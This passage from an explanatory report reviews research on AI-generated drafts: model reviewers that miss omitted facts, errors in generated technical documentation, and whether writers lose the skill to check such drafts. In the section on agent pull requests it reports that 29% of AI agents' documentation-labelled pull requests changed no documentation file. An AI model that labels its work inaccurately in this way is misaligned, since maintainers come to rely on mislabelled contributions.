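Models are especially poor at spotting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to their census, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error and had a model score both. When the error was an added or altered fact, the model gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the review setup. When the error was a missing fact, which leaves no text for the model to check, it did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance.

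The results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Fox and colleagues tried this both as a series of separate steps and as one long prompt. The table applies their detection and false-alarm rates to a made-up set of 100 notes, 25 of which lack an important fact.

| Review by a model | Faulty notes flagged (of 25) | Sound notes flagged (of 75) | Faulty notes missed |
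|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the whole note | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| Lists facts, then checks each in separate steps | 6 | 2 | 19 |
| Lists facts, then checks each within one prompt | 9 | 5 | 16 |

Even the best method misses about two in three errors, so a clean result from a second model is very weak evidence that the draft has none. Such a result could do harm if it leads the writer to read less carefully. The whole-note reviews gave the model little room to reason, and a model from another company did somewhat better, so better rates are possible. Both listing methods also tended to fail when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

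A person can work the same way by listing what the text has to cover before opening the draft. No study here has tested this on people reviewing drafts. The nearest evidence is Fox and colleagues' result with models, where making the list accounted for about a third of the improvement and having to decide whether the note contained each fact accounted for the rest. A writer who jots down an outline and then reads the draft as usual may therefore miss most of the benefit.

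The outline for the child in Biro and colleagues' experiment could be as short as "very thirsty? breathing? check blood sugar". A doctor who had written that would have looked for those points in the draft and found only advice about stomach viruses. Writing the outline takes a few seconds, much less than drafting a reply. But an outline contains only what its writer knows. A doctor who had missed the change in vaccination guidance would have put the old advice in the outline, seen the same advice in the draft and sent the reply. A link to the current guidance would have been more useful for catching that error.

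## What happens to technical documentation when drafts are generated?

Technical documentation tells people how to install, use, repair or build on a product. Its readers are usually in the middle of a task and often act on a sentence before they can tell whether it is true. Phrasing is a small part of a technical writer's work, so generated drafts may be less suited to documentation than its plain prose and patterned pages suggest.

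A technical writer typically starts from the notes of an engineer who knows the product too well to notice what a newcomer lacks. The writer asks what happens if the first step fails, tries the procedure on a real machine and records where it goes wrong. The writer also has to choose what to cover. De Souza, Nikolaev and Koponen (2025) point out in *Generative AI for Technical Writing* that documentation can't cover every possible use of a product, so it should concentrate on the main ones. Picking the main uses takes some knowledge of the readers. A model can turn the engineer's notes into clean prose in seconds, but it has never seen a customer get stuck, and it hasn't tried the steps unless someone has connected it to the product.

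### Why the same words are welcome

Documentation teams often want the sameness that makes a set of stories dull. *Why AI won't replace tech writers*, Getto's article in the trade magazine tcworld, gives the example of installation guides that all run through prerequisites, setup, verification and troubleshooting. Someone who has used one guide knows where to look in the next.

Some teams also restrict the vocabulary. Nieminen (2025), in *Expert in the Loop*, studied how language models might help technical writers at the aircraft maker Saab, who work in Simplified Technical English. This controlled language was originally for aircraft maintenance manuals, and most words in its approved dictionary have only one permitted meaning. Writers use "start", for example, but never "begin", "commence" or "initiate". Many mechanics read the manuals in a second language, and a misreading could leave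 a part loose.

Language models tend to vary their vocabulary within a text, as they did in van Nuenen's rewritten stories, and this makes their drafts less uniform than technical documentation needs to be. If a manual calls the same part "the cover" in step 2 and "the panel" in step 5, the mechanic may look for a second part. Two requests for the same safety warning will also seldom return the same text, so a company that wants identical warnings does better to paste in the approved one. Coyote Tracks' *How are you leveraging AI in your technical writing?*, a technical writer's blog post, advises against expecting a model to stick to a company's style guide, even when the prompt tells it to.

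A team can correct inconsistent wording with a word list, but problems with content are more serious. A page can follow the template perfectly and still contain a false statement or leave out a fact that readers need.

### A procedure that locks out its reader

Suppose a company rents out servers, which are remote computers that customers log in to through a program called SSH. They can use a password, which attackers may guess, or a key, which is a pair of matching files, one on the customer's laptop and one on the server. An engineer wants customers to switch off passwords and jots down "set PasswordAuthentication to no, restart ssh, check login". A model turns the note into a help page.

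> **Turning off password login**
>
> Password login leaves your server exposed to guessing attacks. These steps allow login by key only.
>
> 1. Log in to your server.
> 2. Open the SSH settings file and change `PasswordAuthentication` to `no`.
> 3. Save the file and restart the SSH service.
> 4. Log out, then log in again to confirm that the change worked.

The page is clear, its steps are in the right order, and it ends with a check, but it doesn't mention that the customer must first put a key on the server. A customer without a key could still undo the change after step 3, because restarting the service doesn't close an open session. Step 4 closes that session. The server then refuses the password, so the customer can't log back in to change the setting.

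Three ways of checking the page give different results.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare each step with the engineer's note | Everything matches |
| Follow the steps on the writer's own laptop | Login works, because the writer installed a key two years ago |
| Follow the steps on a new server, from a laptop with no key | The server refuses the login at step 4 |

Only the third check exposes the omission. The engineer who reviews the page also has a key, so they can just as easily overlook the missing step. The test needs a fresh machine and a tester who follows only the instructions on the page.

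The failed login also prompts the writer to ask the engineer how a locked-out customer gets back in. The company's control panel turns out to have a recovery console, which nobody had mentioned. The writer can now revise the page.

> **Before you start**
>
> Install your key on the server and check that you can log in with it without being asked for your account password. Anyone else who uses this server must do the same.
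>
> 1. Log in to your server and keep this window open until you finish.
> 2. Open the SSH settings file and change `PasswordAuthentication` to `no`.
> 3. Save the file and restart the SSH service.
> 4. Open a second window and log in with your key. If the server refuses, use the first window to change the setting back to `yes` and restart the service.
>
> If you are locked out, open the recovery console in your control panel.

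Steps 2 and 3 are unchanged because the model had phrased them well. Everything new came from the failed login and the conversation that followed.

### Errors in generated documentation

A missing prerequisite also appears in the study by de Souza and colleagues, though human and software judgments differed on whether it mattered. In spring 2024 the researchers used an internal Nokia chatbot that drew on the public documentation of a Nokia product for controlling networks from within a program. They ran 12 requests through three models at two temperatures, producing 72 responses, some of them whole pages. A professional technical writer who knew the product scored each response from 0 to 1, deducting 0.25 for an error that caused no real confusion, 0.5 for a seriously misleading one, and 0.75 for one that could harm the company's image. GPT-4's responses averaged above 0.75, GPT-3.5's above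 0.5, and those of Mistral 7B, a small open model, below 0.5.

One request was for an example of attaching a device to a "slice", a section of the network set aside for one use. GPT-4's code was correct, but its answer did not mention that the slice must be active first. The technical writer gave it full marks, reasoning that this note belonged on the full documentation page and not in a reply to a direct question. A second copy of GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the answer 0.25 because of the omission. Both positions are defensible, because a chatbot's reply can leave out a prerequisite that would be dangerous to omit from a page that stands alone.

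Fox and colleagues found that models reviewing clinical notes mostly overlooked missing facts. The judge in the Nokia study could compare the answer with the official page, which probably made the gap easier to spot. But its scoring was erratic. On its own scale, 0.25 meant major errors and 0.75 meant a correct answer, and it had described this answer as correct. Across all 72 responses, its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with the technical writer's (0.27, where 1 is the strongest possible). De Souza and colleagues concluded that models were not ready to write documentation alone. Their conclusion rests on one evaluator's assessment of models from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest.

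A larger study counted false statements in documentation for programmers. An application programming interface, or API, is the set of commands that one piece of software offers to other programs, and its documentation explains what each command does. Kou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge*, built a system called AutoDoc that writes such documents from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. It works in four steps:

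1. A search model finds the ten answers most likely to contain each of seven kinds of information, such as what the API does, how fast it is and what to use instead.
2. GPT-4o extracts the relevant facts from each answer.
3. GPT-4o checks whether the answer really supports each fact, and the system drops those that fail.
4. GPT-4o merges the remaining facts into one document and removes repetition.

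The researchers checked every statement in the documents for 48 APIs against other sources and counted partly correct statements as wrong. Of AutoDoc's statements, 96.2% were correct, compared with 90.4% to 93.2% when GPT-4o wrote the documents directly from a prompt. Because each document contains many statements, AutoDoc still made 38 errors in the 48 documents, or about four for every five documents. GPT-4o alone made two to three per document.

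Five of the 38 errors came from Stack Overflow answers that were wrong, and 14 came from misreading a correct answer. The model invented the other 19. In one case it described a `delete()` command that removes the last item from a Java linked list, but no such command exists. A programmer who tries it gets an error message straight away. Some of the misreadings would do more damage. The model turned an answer about MP3 files into a general statement that an Android media player accepts any audio file, when it supports only certain formats. A programmer who relied on this might discover the mistake only when a customer opened an unsupported file.

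Accuracy depended heavily on how widely programmers use the API. The last two columns of the table were calculated by multiplying out the percentages that Kou and colleagues report.

| How widely used the API is | Correct | Statements per document | Wrong statements per document | Correct statements missing from the official documentation, per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 99.1% | 22.9 | 0.2 | 9.4 |
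| Middle | 96.3% | 26.1 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| Bottom tenth | 91.1% | 14.0 | 1.2 | 3.7 |

Readers get about 46 new facts for each wrong statement when the API is popular, but only three when it is obscure. Few people discuss obscure APIs on Stack Overflow, so the search finds almost nothing, and GPT-4o fills the sections from what it learned in training. A better model would presumably make fewer errors in all three rows, but it would still have less to work from for obscure APIs.

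Petrachini, de França and Araújo (2026), in *Context Matters*, removed the descriptions from 6,932 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) in 12 established Python projects. They then had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2 write new ones from the code itself. The typical generated description was 586 characters long, about six times as long as the developers' own. All three models came closer to the developers' text when they were also given the descriptions of neighbouring code.

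Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then ranked the developers' description of a function against two generated ones, for about 1,000 functions per generating model. It ranked the developers' version first in 42% to 53% of cases against GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, where chance would give a third, but in under 10% against Gemini. This is good evidence that another model ranks Gemini's descriptions highly, but weaker evidence that programmers would prefer them, because two of the researchers barely agreed with each other when they ranked 20 of the sets themselves (0.11, where 1 is full agreement).

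In one case the developers' version won because it mentioned that the function does nothing when two possible positions for a label are equally free, which both generated versions omitted. Petrachini and colleagues warn that plausible but wrong descriptions can lead programmers to misuse code and create security holes. They advise treating generated descriptions as drafts that a developer must validate, especially for public interfaces and security-sensitive code, but they did not test how well developers do this.

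### What people change after an AI agent

Public software projects record who changed what, so it is possible to see what happens to generated documentation after someone submits it. Contributors submit changes as pull requests, which the people who run the project can discuss, accept or refuse. Some contributors are now AI agents, programs that carry out a task and submit the result themselves.

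In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,997 documentation pull requests from GitHub projects that more than 500 users had starred (bookmarked). AI agents submitted 1,478 of them and people submitted 519. OpenAI's Codex submitted 45% of the agents' pull requests.

The ratio of nearly three to one is weak evidence of who writes documentation in general, because the pull requests come from AIDev, a public collection that covers only projects where agents have contributed. Before Yamasaki and colleagues applied any filter, AIDev held about five times as many pull requests by agents (33,596) as by people (6,618).

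Some pull requests labelled as documentation also changed no documentation file. This was true of 29.0% of those by agents, compared with 16.6% of those by people. The researchers see this as a breach of the convention that the label is only for documentation changes. But they identified documentation by file type and folder, so a pull request that only improved the descriptions inside a program's code would count as changing none.

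Agents and people mostly worked on separate files. Agents alone edited 66.1% of the changed files, people alone edited 30.2%, and both edited 3.7%. To see how people treated the agents' work, Yamasaki and colleagues examined the 119 files that a person had edited after an agent. For each file, they compared the number of lines the agent had added with the number the person then deleted.

| What the person did | Files | Share of files |
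|---|---|---|
| Deleted no lines | 41 | 34.5% |
| Deleted some lines, but no more than the agent had added | 61 | 51.3% |
| Deleted more lines than the agent had added | 17 | 14.3% |

Files where additions outweighed deletions kept 86.8% of the agent's lines on average, with a median of 98.7%. Both figures exclude the 17 files with the heaviest cutting, so they are too high for the whole set.

Yamasaki and colleagues worry that projects accept agents' documentation with little scrutiny. They may be right, but a low number of deletions can't show it. Software that tracks changes line by line records an edited line as one deletion and one addition. A person who deleted nothing therefore left every existing line unchanged, and since the file still changed, they almost certainly added something. Someone who tested the page about password login and added a missing warning above it would be among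 the 41.

Reviewers can also do their work without editing the file. They may ask for a correction in a comment, and if the agent makes it, the change counts as the agent's. They may reject the pull request, or read the draft carefully and find nothing to delete because it is accurate.

The count also doesn't check whether the deleted lines were the agent's own, so a person could delete more lines than the agent had added. The study has no figures for what people delete after another person's edit, so we can't tell whether 98.7% is unusually high. Yamasaki and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider additions or review discussions, and they plan to do so.

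The figures don't show that the reviews were good, either. The doctors who sent faulty replies to patients unchanged, perhaps out of automation bias, would also have made very few deletions. And the much larger group of files that only agents edited has no human deletions to count.

### How technical writers see it

Technical writers use AI widely but don't trust it much. The Content Wrangler ran its *2026 State of AI in Technical Documentation Survey* with a company called Promptitude. About 400 people answered, and nearly half had worked in the field for more than 20 years. According to Promptitude's report (2026), half used AI regularly and another 27% occasionally. The most common task was editing for clarity, tone or consistency (67%), followed by drafting new content (57%). Only 2.3% were very confident in AI's accuracy, while 33% were somewhat or very unconfident.

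Accuracy was also the most commonly named obstacle to wider use, cited by 70% of respondents. Half named security restrictions, and 44% named poor integration with their existing tools. Abel (2026) nevertheless concludes from the survey in *AI In Technical Documentation* that the biggest obstacles are organisational and structural. Technical writers seem to give more weight to errors than he does.

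A second survey, by the documentation software company GitBook, found more AI use. GitBook's *The State of Docs Report 2026 is live! Here are the highlights* (2026) reports that 76% of more than 1,100 respondents used AI regularly in their documentation work. Of these, 56% spent less time writing and more time editing and reviewing. Watson's *Documentation as infrastructure* reports from the same survey that drafting took less time for 44% of respondents and fact-checking took more time for 43%. Respondents to both surveys were self-selected, and GitBook sells AI features, so its respondents may be keener on AI than technical writers in general.

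The maintainer of the documentation for Ubuntu Server, a widely used operating system, gives a more detailed account in Ubuntu Server Gazette's *AI-bots shall eat my docs…*. The author refused from the start to let a model write new pages or make major changes to old ones, arguing that models need reliable sources written by experts and that the Ubuntu pages are meant to be one of them. The experiments therefore covered only chores, using models available in late 2025.

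The best result was short search engine descriptions for almost 250 pages, which saved the team one to two weeks. The worst involved a list of 1,127 words that the spellchecker was supposed to ignore. The author checked it by hand and found 843 entries that didn't belong. Three of the models removed between 90 and 217 entries, and a fourth removed nearly everything. The models could correct spelling but couldn't judge which words belonged on the list.

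A third task was to convert 53 pages from one file format to another. About 95% of the results were correct, but on two pages the text no longer matched the published version, and the author never found out why. Changes like these are hard to catch because people don't expect a format conversion to alter the words. Getto describes the same risk in editing, where a model asked to smooth a sentence may remove a technical term or alter a step. He suggests having the model mark its changes so the writer can accept or reject each one.

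For each task that saved time at the start, the Ubuntu author spent two or three times as long reviewing the work as they would have spent reviewing a colleague's. This is one person's estimate, but it fits the survey in which drafting got faster and fact-checking got slower.

### Filler, or better than nothing

Critics of generated documentation say that it floods projects with boilerplate. *Recording of Coffee and Content episode*, from the technical writing blog I'd Rather Be Writing, lists "README" style (after the introductory file that comes with a piece of software) among its common faults, along with invented facts and legal liability. In Petrachini and colleagues' study, one description of a one-line function, written without access to the neighbouring documentation, was padded with advice on saving memory that nothing in the code supported. Readers have to get through such text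 to find the sentence they need, and its length can make it look thorough.

Much software, however, has poor documentation or none. JetBrains' *Tech Writing* (2023) reports that in a survey of software developers, only 10% of those who wrote documentation were technical writers by job title. A generated page will therefore often replace a programmer's hurried note or an empty page, and only sometimes a professional's work. Yamasaki and colleagues cite an analysis of README files from 393 projects, which found that many files gave plenty of instructions but left out the project's purpose or status. ITPro's *If software development were an F1 race* describes a Stack Overflow survey in which poor documentation hurt the least experienced developers most, and 39% of respondents had no plans to use AI to document code.

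AutoDoc provides the best evidence that generation can fill these gaps, since 34.4% of its correct statements were missing from the official documentation. But AutoDoc collected those facts from Stack Overflow, where people had already written them down. This is useful, though quite different from documenting something nobody has explained. An internal tool at a small company has no Stack Overflow answers, so its generated documentation would probably resemble the bottom row of the table, or be worse.

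For such a tool the model would have to work from the code. Petrachini and colleagues did not test this case, because they kept only functions from files that already had documentation at every level. They also found that nearby documentation improved the results. Both points support the Ubuntu author's view that models do best where good documentation already exists. Code shows what a function does, but often not why someone wrote it or what a user has to do first.

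Whether a generated page is better than an empty one also depends on how people discover its errors. An invented command fails the first time someone runs it, and a developer can catch it beforehand by testing every example automatically. passo.uno's *What's wrong with AI-generated docs* (2025), by a technical writer who is otherwise critical of generated documentation, accepts it for API references and code snippets, which developers can check this way. But the page about password login works for everyone who already has a key, so it could stay up for months until someone without one follows it.

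Without the page, that customer would have had to ask someone, who would probably have mentioned the key. So whether the boilerplate argument holds depends on the page. A generated draft is usually better than nothing for a reference entry that a program can check, even if the draft is wordy. But an untested draft can be worse than an empty page when the procedure it describes can lock people out, lose their data or injure them. A note saying that nobody has tried the steps would be more honest, but warnings about AI did little to change people's behaviour in the experiments on opinion writing. Running the steps once on a clean machine would help more.

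## Do writers lose the skill they need to check drafts?

Trying the steps on a clean machine exposes a faulty procedure, but most kinds of text have no such test. Someone has to read the job post or the reply to a patient and notice what is wrong. The fear that generated drafts wear away this ability rests on an argument in three steps:

1. People learn to judge texts largely by writing many of their own.
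2. Someone who starts from generated drafts writes much less.
3. People who approve generated drafts will therefore become worse at judging them.

People clearly write less when a model drafts for them, though how much less varies. Noy and Zhang's participants stayed active for about three minutes after pasting in a draft, while Jo and Raghavan's story writers took almost as long as people without AI. The evidence that writing builds judgement is indirect, and it is still only a prediction that people who approve AI drafts get worse at checking them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) compares recent experiments on what people can do once AI help ends, and concludes that none of them can replace a test of checking skill given after a delay.

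### What writing does for its author

Critics of generated drafts often say that writing is thinking. In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, the economist Johan Fourie (2026) argues that this slogan conflates several questions. He says writing produces both a text now and the judgement its author will have next year. A generated draft can improve the text while weakening the author's judgement, and this loss isn't visible in the finished text.

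Fourie also divides writing into tasks. He thinks authors can often safely hand over the work of putting settled content into grammatical sentences, but learn more from making a vague idea explicit enough to inspect. The economist Deirdre McCloskey rejected this kind of division in 1985, arguing that authors discover the details of an argument, and often its flaws, only by writing it out. Fourie accepts that writing forms ideas and concedes that he can't fully answer her. He expects composing and judging to be hardest to separate in an original argument based on unsettled evidence, and easiest in a routine description of a method.

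His model of the author's side can be simplified to

judgement next year = (1 − δ) × judgement this year + practice

where δ is the share that fades with disuse. Practice has four sources: putting ideas into one's own words, revising, checking against evidence, and getting feedback from others.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a writer's judgement starts at 100 points and loses a tenth of its value each year, so the writer needs 10 points' worth of practice a year to maintain it. If 6 of those points come from writing first drafts and the writer stops writing them, judgement falls to 94 after one year and 89 after two, and eventually levels off at 40. If revising and checking generated drafts supplies the missing 6 points, judgement stays at 100. Much of the disagreement about deskilling is about how much of the lost practice revising and checking can replace.

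Nobody has measured these quantities for writers. Fourie cites a review of 86 studies, which found that people remembered material better when they generated it than when they read it, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Most of those studies used simple verbal material, and the advantage shrank as the material became more complex. In another review, of 56 school experiments, writing about science, social studies or mathematics improved learning by about 0.3 standard deviations. Both reviews support the first step only indirectly, because they measured memory and learning rather than judgement of a draft.

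Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment is more relevant to this question. Trained writers usually preferred the human passage to the one from a prompted model, while other readers did not. But people who already judge prose well may be more likely to train as writers, so training may not explain all of the difference.

### Essays, brain activity and recall

In the most widely reported study of the question, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays in three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. The researchers recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp and measured connectivity, which is how strongly the signals at different electrodes are linked. Connectivity was strongest in people without tools, weaker in those with a search engine and weakest in those with ChatGPT.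 ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes after finishing.

In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone, and showed reduced connectivity in two brain-wave frequency ranges, which the researchers interpret as under-engagement. Those who had written alone now used ChatGPT. They remembered more of their essays, and their brain activity resembled that of the search engine group. The researchers conclude that over four months ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels".

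The fourth session is the most relevant here because habitual users had to write without help, but it is weak evidence. Only 18 people took part, split between two groups, and there was no comparison group that wrote alone in every session. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, add that participants were returning to essay questions they had already answered, so familiarity may have affected the results. They also point out that the original paper contradicts itself about this session. According to its results section, former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than people who had just switched to ChatGPT, but according to its discussion, they quoted them less accurately.

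They object mainly to the size of the sample. By their calculation, the study needed about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, and even the more usual 80% chance would take roughly 100. They also object to how the researchers counted connections. A connection counted if it was significantly stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall.

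The quoting result is perhaps the easiest to read too much into. People who took sentences from ChatGPT would naturally find them harder to recite, and a good editor doesn't need to recite a text. Search engine users quoted as accurately as people without tools, which doesn't fit the idea that recall falls steadily as outside help increases. Stanković and colleagues see no strong evidence that using ChatGPT harmed performance itself.

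Kosmyna's team has also urged caution, calling the study preliminary on the project's web page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. The team leaves to future work a larger and more varied sample, other models, and long-term effects on memory and writing fluency. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports similar warnings from other scientists.

### Writing after the tool is gone

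In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested how well people write unaided after practising with AI, and found that the practice helped. Kosmyna and colleagues did not test this. In one experiment, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as making a text easy to read. Some then practised by rewriting a poor cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles instantly. Others practised without the tool, and a third group didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI, and most did so again the next day.

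People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, both straight away (d = 0.38) and a day later (d = 0.41). (Cohen's d can be read in the same way as Hedges' g.) They had pressed only about a quarter as many keys while practising as the other group. People who had practised alone did no better the next day than those who hadn't practised at all (d = 0.05).

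In another of their experiments, people who only looked at a letter that AI had rewritten improved as much as those who had used the tool, which suggests that they learned from seeing a good example. A further experiment compared the tool with feedback from 49 professional editors who had an average of 25 years' experience. People who had practised with AI then wrote slightly better letters alone than those who had received the editors' feedback (d = 0.20), but outside readers were equally likely to offer either group an interview.

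These results show that less effort doesn't always mean less learning. They are weaker evidence about the first step of the deskilling argument, because people practised alone for about four minutes with no example to learn from, which is very different from years of drafting with an editor. GPT-4o also scored the letters on the five principles that the tool applied, although its scores agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

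The test suits the question well in one respect, since rewriting someone else's poor letter is a kind of editing. But it measured style, not whether anyone noticed a false claim, and each person used the tool only once.

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed people for longer. Sixty-one students did two creative tasks a day for a week, such as listing unusual uses for a pen or inventing features for a product. About half had ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth. While they had it, they did better than the others on most measures, but on the seventh day, without it, their advantage almost disappeared. A follow-up on the thirtieth day gave much the same result, so the study found no lasting gain or loss in creativity compared with the control group.

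The former ChatGPT users' ideas stayed more alike than the control group's. The average similarity between ideas was about the same in both groups at the start (0.35 and 0.36). On the thirtieth day, when everyone listed uses for a sponge without help, it was 0.39 among former ChatGPT users and 0.33 in the control group. The gap is small and comes from about 30 people per group, whose similarity scores are not independent. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, by contrast, traces of generated text disappeared once students wrote alone. Both findings could be true if people drop a model's wording sooner than its ideas.

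A third study, *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025), removed the AI but compared only different kinds of assistant. It found no significant difference between them in students' unaided writing. Students who knew more about generative AI scored slightly higher, but the researchers do not treat this as evidence of long-term learning.

### Fractions, puzzles and code

Experiments outside writing more often find harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. Some people could use GPT-5, which already had each solution, so they could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems.

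In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems and the control group solved 74% (d = −0.45). The AI group also skipped more of these problems. But the researchers had excluded anyone who couldn't solve three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

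A second experiment, with 667 people, began with an unaided test instead. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77% (d = −0.20), or about one fewer problem solved for every five or six people. The difference in how often people skipped problems could now be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found harm.

Most of the harm was among people who asked the AI for answers. They made up 61% of the AI group and solved 65% of the last problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. All the groups started at a similar level, but people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. A quarter of an hour is too short to forget fractions, so people who copied answers more likely missed the practice the control group got, or were less willing to make an effort once the help was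 gone.

Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. When help cost less, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse after it ended. They also scored higher with AI than they could alone. A manager who judges an employee's ability to check drafts from work produced with AI could therefore overestimate that ability.

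Programming provides the closest parallel to checking a draft, because programmers check code they didn't write by reading and debugging it. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 people learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. They also weren't significantly faster. The trial was small and covered a single new skill.

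The table shows how people did without AI after using it, compared with those who had worked without it throughout. Bastani and colleagues, whose experiment Fourie describes, gave secondary-school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics.

| Study | Unaided test | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lira and colleagues, first writing experiment | Rewriting a cover letter, next day | d = +0.41 |
| Lira and colleagues, later repeat | Rewriting a cover letter, next day | d = +0.29 |
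| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | Creative tasks, after 1 day and about 3 weeks | No clear difference |
| Liu, Christian and colleagues, first experiment | Fractions, immediately | d = −0.45 |
| Liu, Christian and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions, immediately | d = −0.20 |
| Bastani and colleagues | School mathematics | Scores 17% lower |

Bastani and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 that gave guidance but not direct answers. It raised scores during practice by 127%, against 48% for the ordinary version, and largely avoided the later harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that found neither harm nor learning after the help ended.

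Lira and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference between writing and mathematics may be that a good letter shows how it works, while the answer to a fraction problem doesn't. A generated draft may therefore teach someone what clear prose looks like without teaching them how to check whether its claims are true.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Most of these experiments involve people practising or learning something. They are evidence about skills that people may never acquire, and much weaker evidence about an experienced editor who starts using generated drafts. The simplified version of Fourie's model shows why the two cases differ. The table uses the same invented numbers as before, with a beginner who starts at 10.

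| | Start | After ten years of writing their own drafts | After ten years of generated drafts, with no extra practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced writer | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Beginner | 10 | 69 | 30 |

An experienced writer who stops drafting is still twice as good after ten years as a beginner who never started drafting. An organisation could therefore use generated drafts for years without noticing a problem, because the people approving them had already learned to draft.

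The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors whose hospitals had introduced software that helps spot adenomas. In procedures done without the software, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign the software at random, so something else may explain the fall. An earlier randomised trial found that the same kind of software didn't improve detection, which makes it harder to argue that the doctors had come to depend on it.

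Aviation has a longer record with automation. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, it leaves pilots' manual skills mostly intact but weakens their awareness of the situation and ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. If writers followed the same pattern, they could still write decent sentences but would be slower to notice that a draft rests on a wrong premise.

Beginners have traditionally learned to check drafts in junior jobs. A junior writes, a senior marks up the copy, and the junior learns from the corrections. If a model writes the copy, the senior may correct only the model's work, and the junior may start by approving text without having learned what to look for. The international standard for post-editing machine translation avoids this by requiring post-editors to have much the same competence as other translators, but that assumes people can still acquire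 it somewhere.

An employer has little reason to pay for this learning. Fourie gives future judgement a weight, ω, relative to the quality of today's text, and suggests that a journal editor assessing one submission might set ω near zero, but a university shouldn't. By the same logic, a company that expects its juniors to leave within two years would set it low. Fourie compares this to Adam Smith's account of the division of labour, which raised output but dulled workers who repeated a few simple operations. Smith's remedy was education, so that another institution would teach what the job no longer did.

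Freelancers have no employer to train them. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that generative AI is changing the work clients offer them from producing things to validating what a model produced, and that they lack the mentors who help employees adapt. It is a position paper and doesn't measure this effect. The experiments can't show how many junior writing and editing jobs have disappeared, or whether the remaining ones still teach the work. A proposal to start new graduates on an AI rewrite desk would keep junior jobs, but the graduates would learn to judge drafts only if rewriting gave them enough practice.

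### Is editing enough practice?

Editing is a form of practice, and Fourie's model includes it as practice. Many students submit an essay once, get a grade and rarely revise it. An AI model that points out a contradiction and makes them fix it could give them more practice than writing alone. Lira and colleagues' results support this, since 95% of people who practised with the tool made at least one change to its text. But only people who edit get the practice. Many of Noy and Zhang's participants submitted ChatGPT's first output unchanged, and the Indian eye surgeons made no changes to most of the drafts they could edit by hand.

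Editing may also be less rewarding. Fourie cites four experiments with 3,562 people in which working with a generative model improved people's results but left them less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. Another experiment found no loss of motivation. If the effect is real, people would have less reason to keep practising on their own.

A second reply is that writers will need different skills, such as specifying what a text should do and checking the result. Some writers in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) described this change, including one who was learning to write better prompts and to edit AI copy for tone and nuance. But writers also reported putting less effort into maintaining their proofreading and correcting skills, tasks they now left to AI. People need those skills to check a draft, and models often miss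 errors in text that other models wrote. Another respondent spent less time learning new skills because "I could easily rely on AI to perform it for me".

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), a survey of 319 knowledge workers by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft, found that people described their critical thinking as shifting towards verifying information and fitting the AI's answers into their work. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their effort on particular tasks and did not test their skill, so it can't show that trusting AI made them worse at thinking critically or that they judged their effort correctly.

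The oldest reply is that people had the same fear about earlier tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus warns that writing will weaken memory and make people seem wise when they are not. Fourie thinks Thamus was right about memory but did not foresee what people could do with written records. Word processors are a closer comparison. In a 1994 study that Fourie cites, writers using them revised more often, but a larger share of their revisions left the meaning unchanged.

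Word processors and printing presses did not normally supply an argument, however. A ghostwriter or a secretary who composed letters from brief instructions could, but few people could afford to have someone else write everything for them. Those who did could also have someone who had learned to write check the drafts.

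## How should writer and model divide the work?

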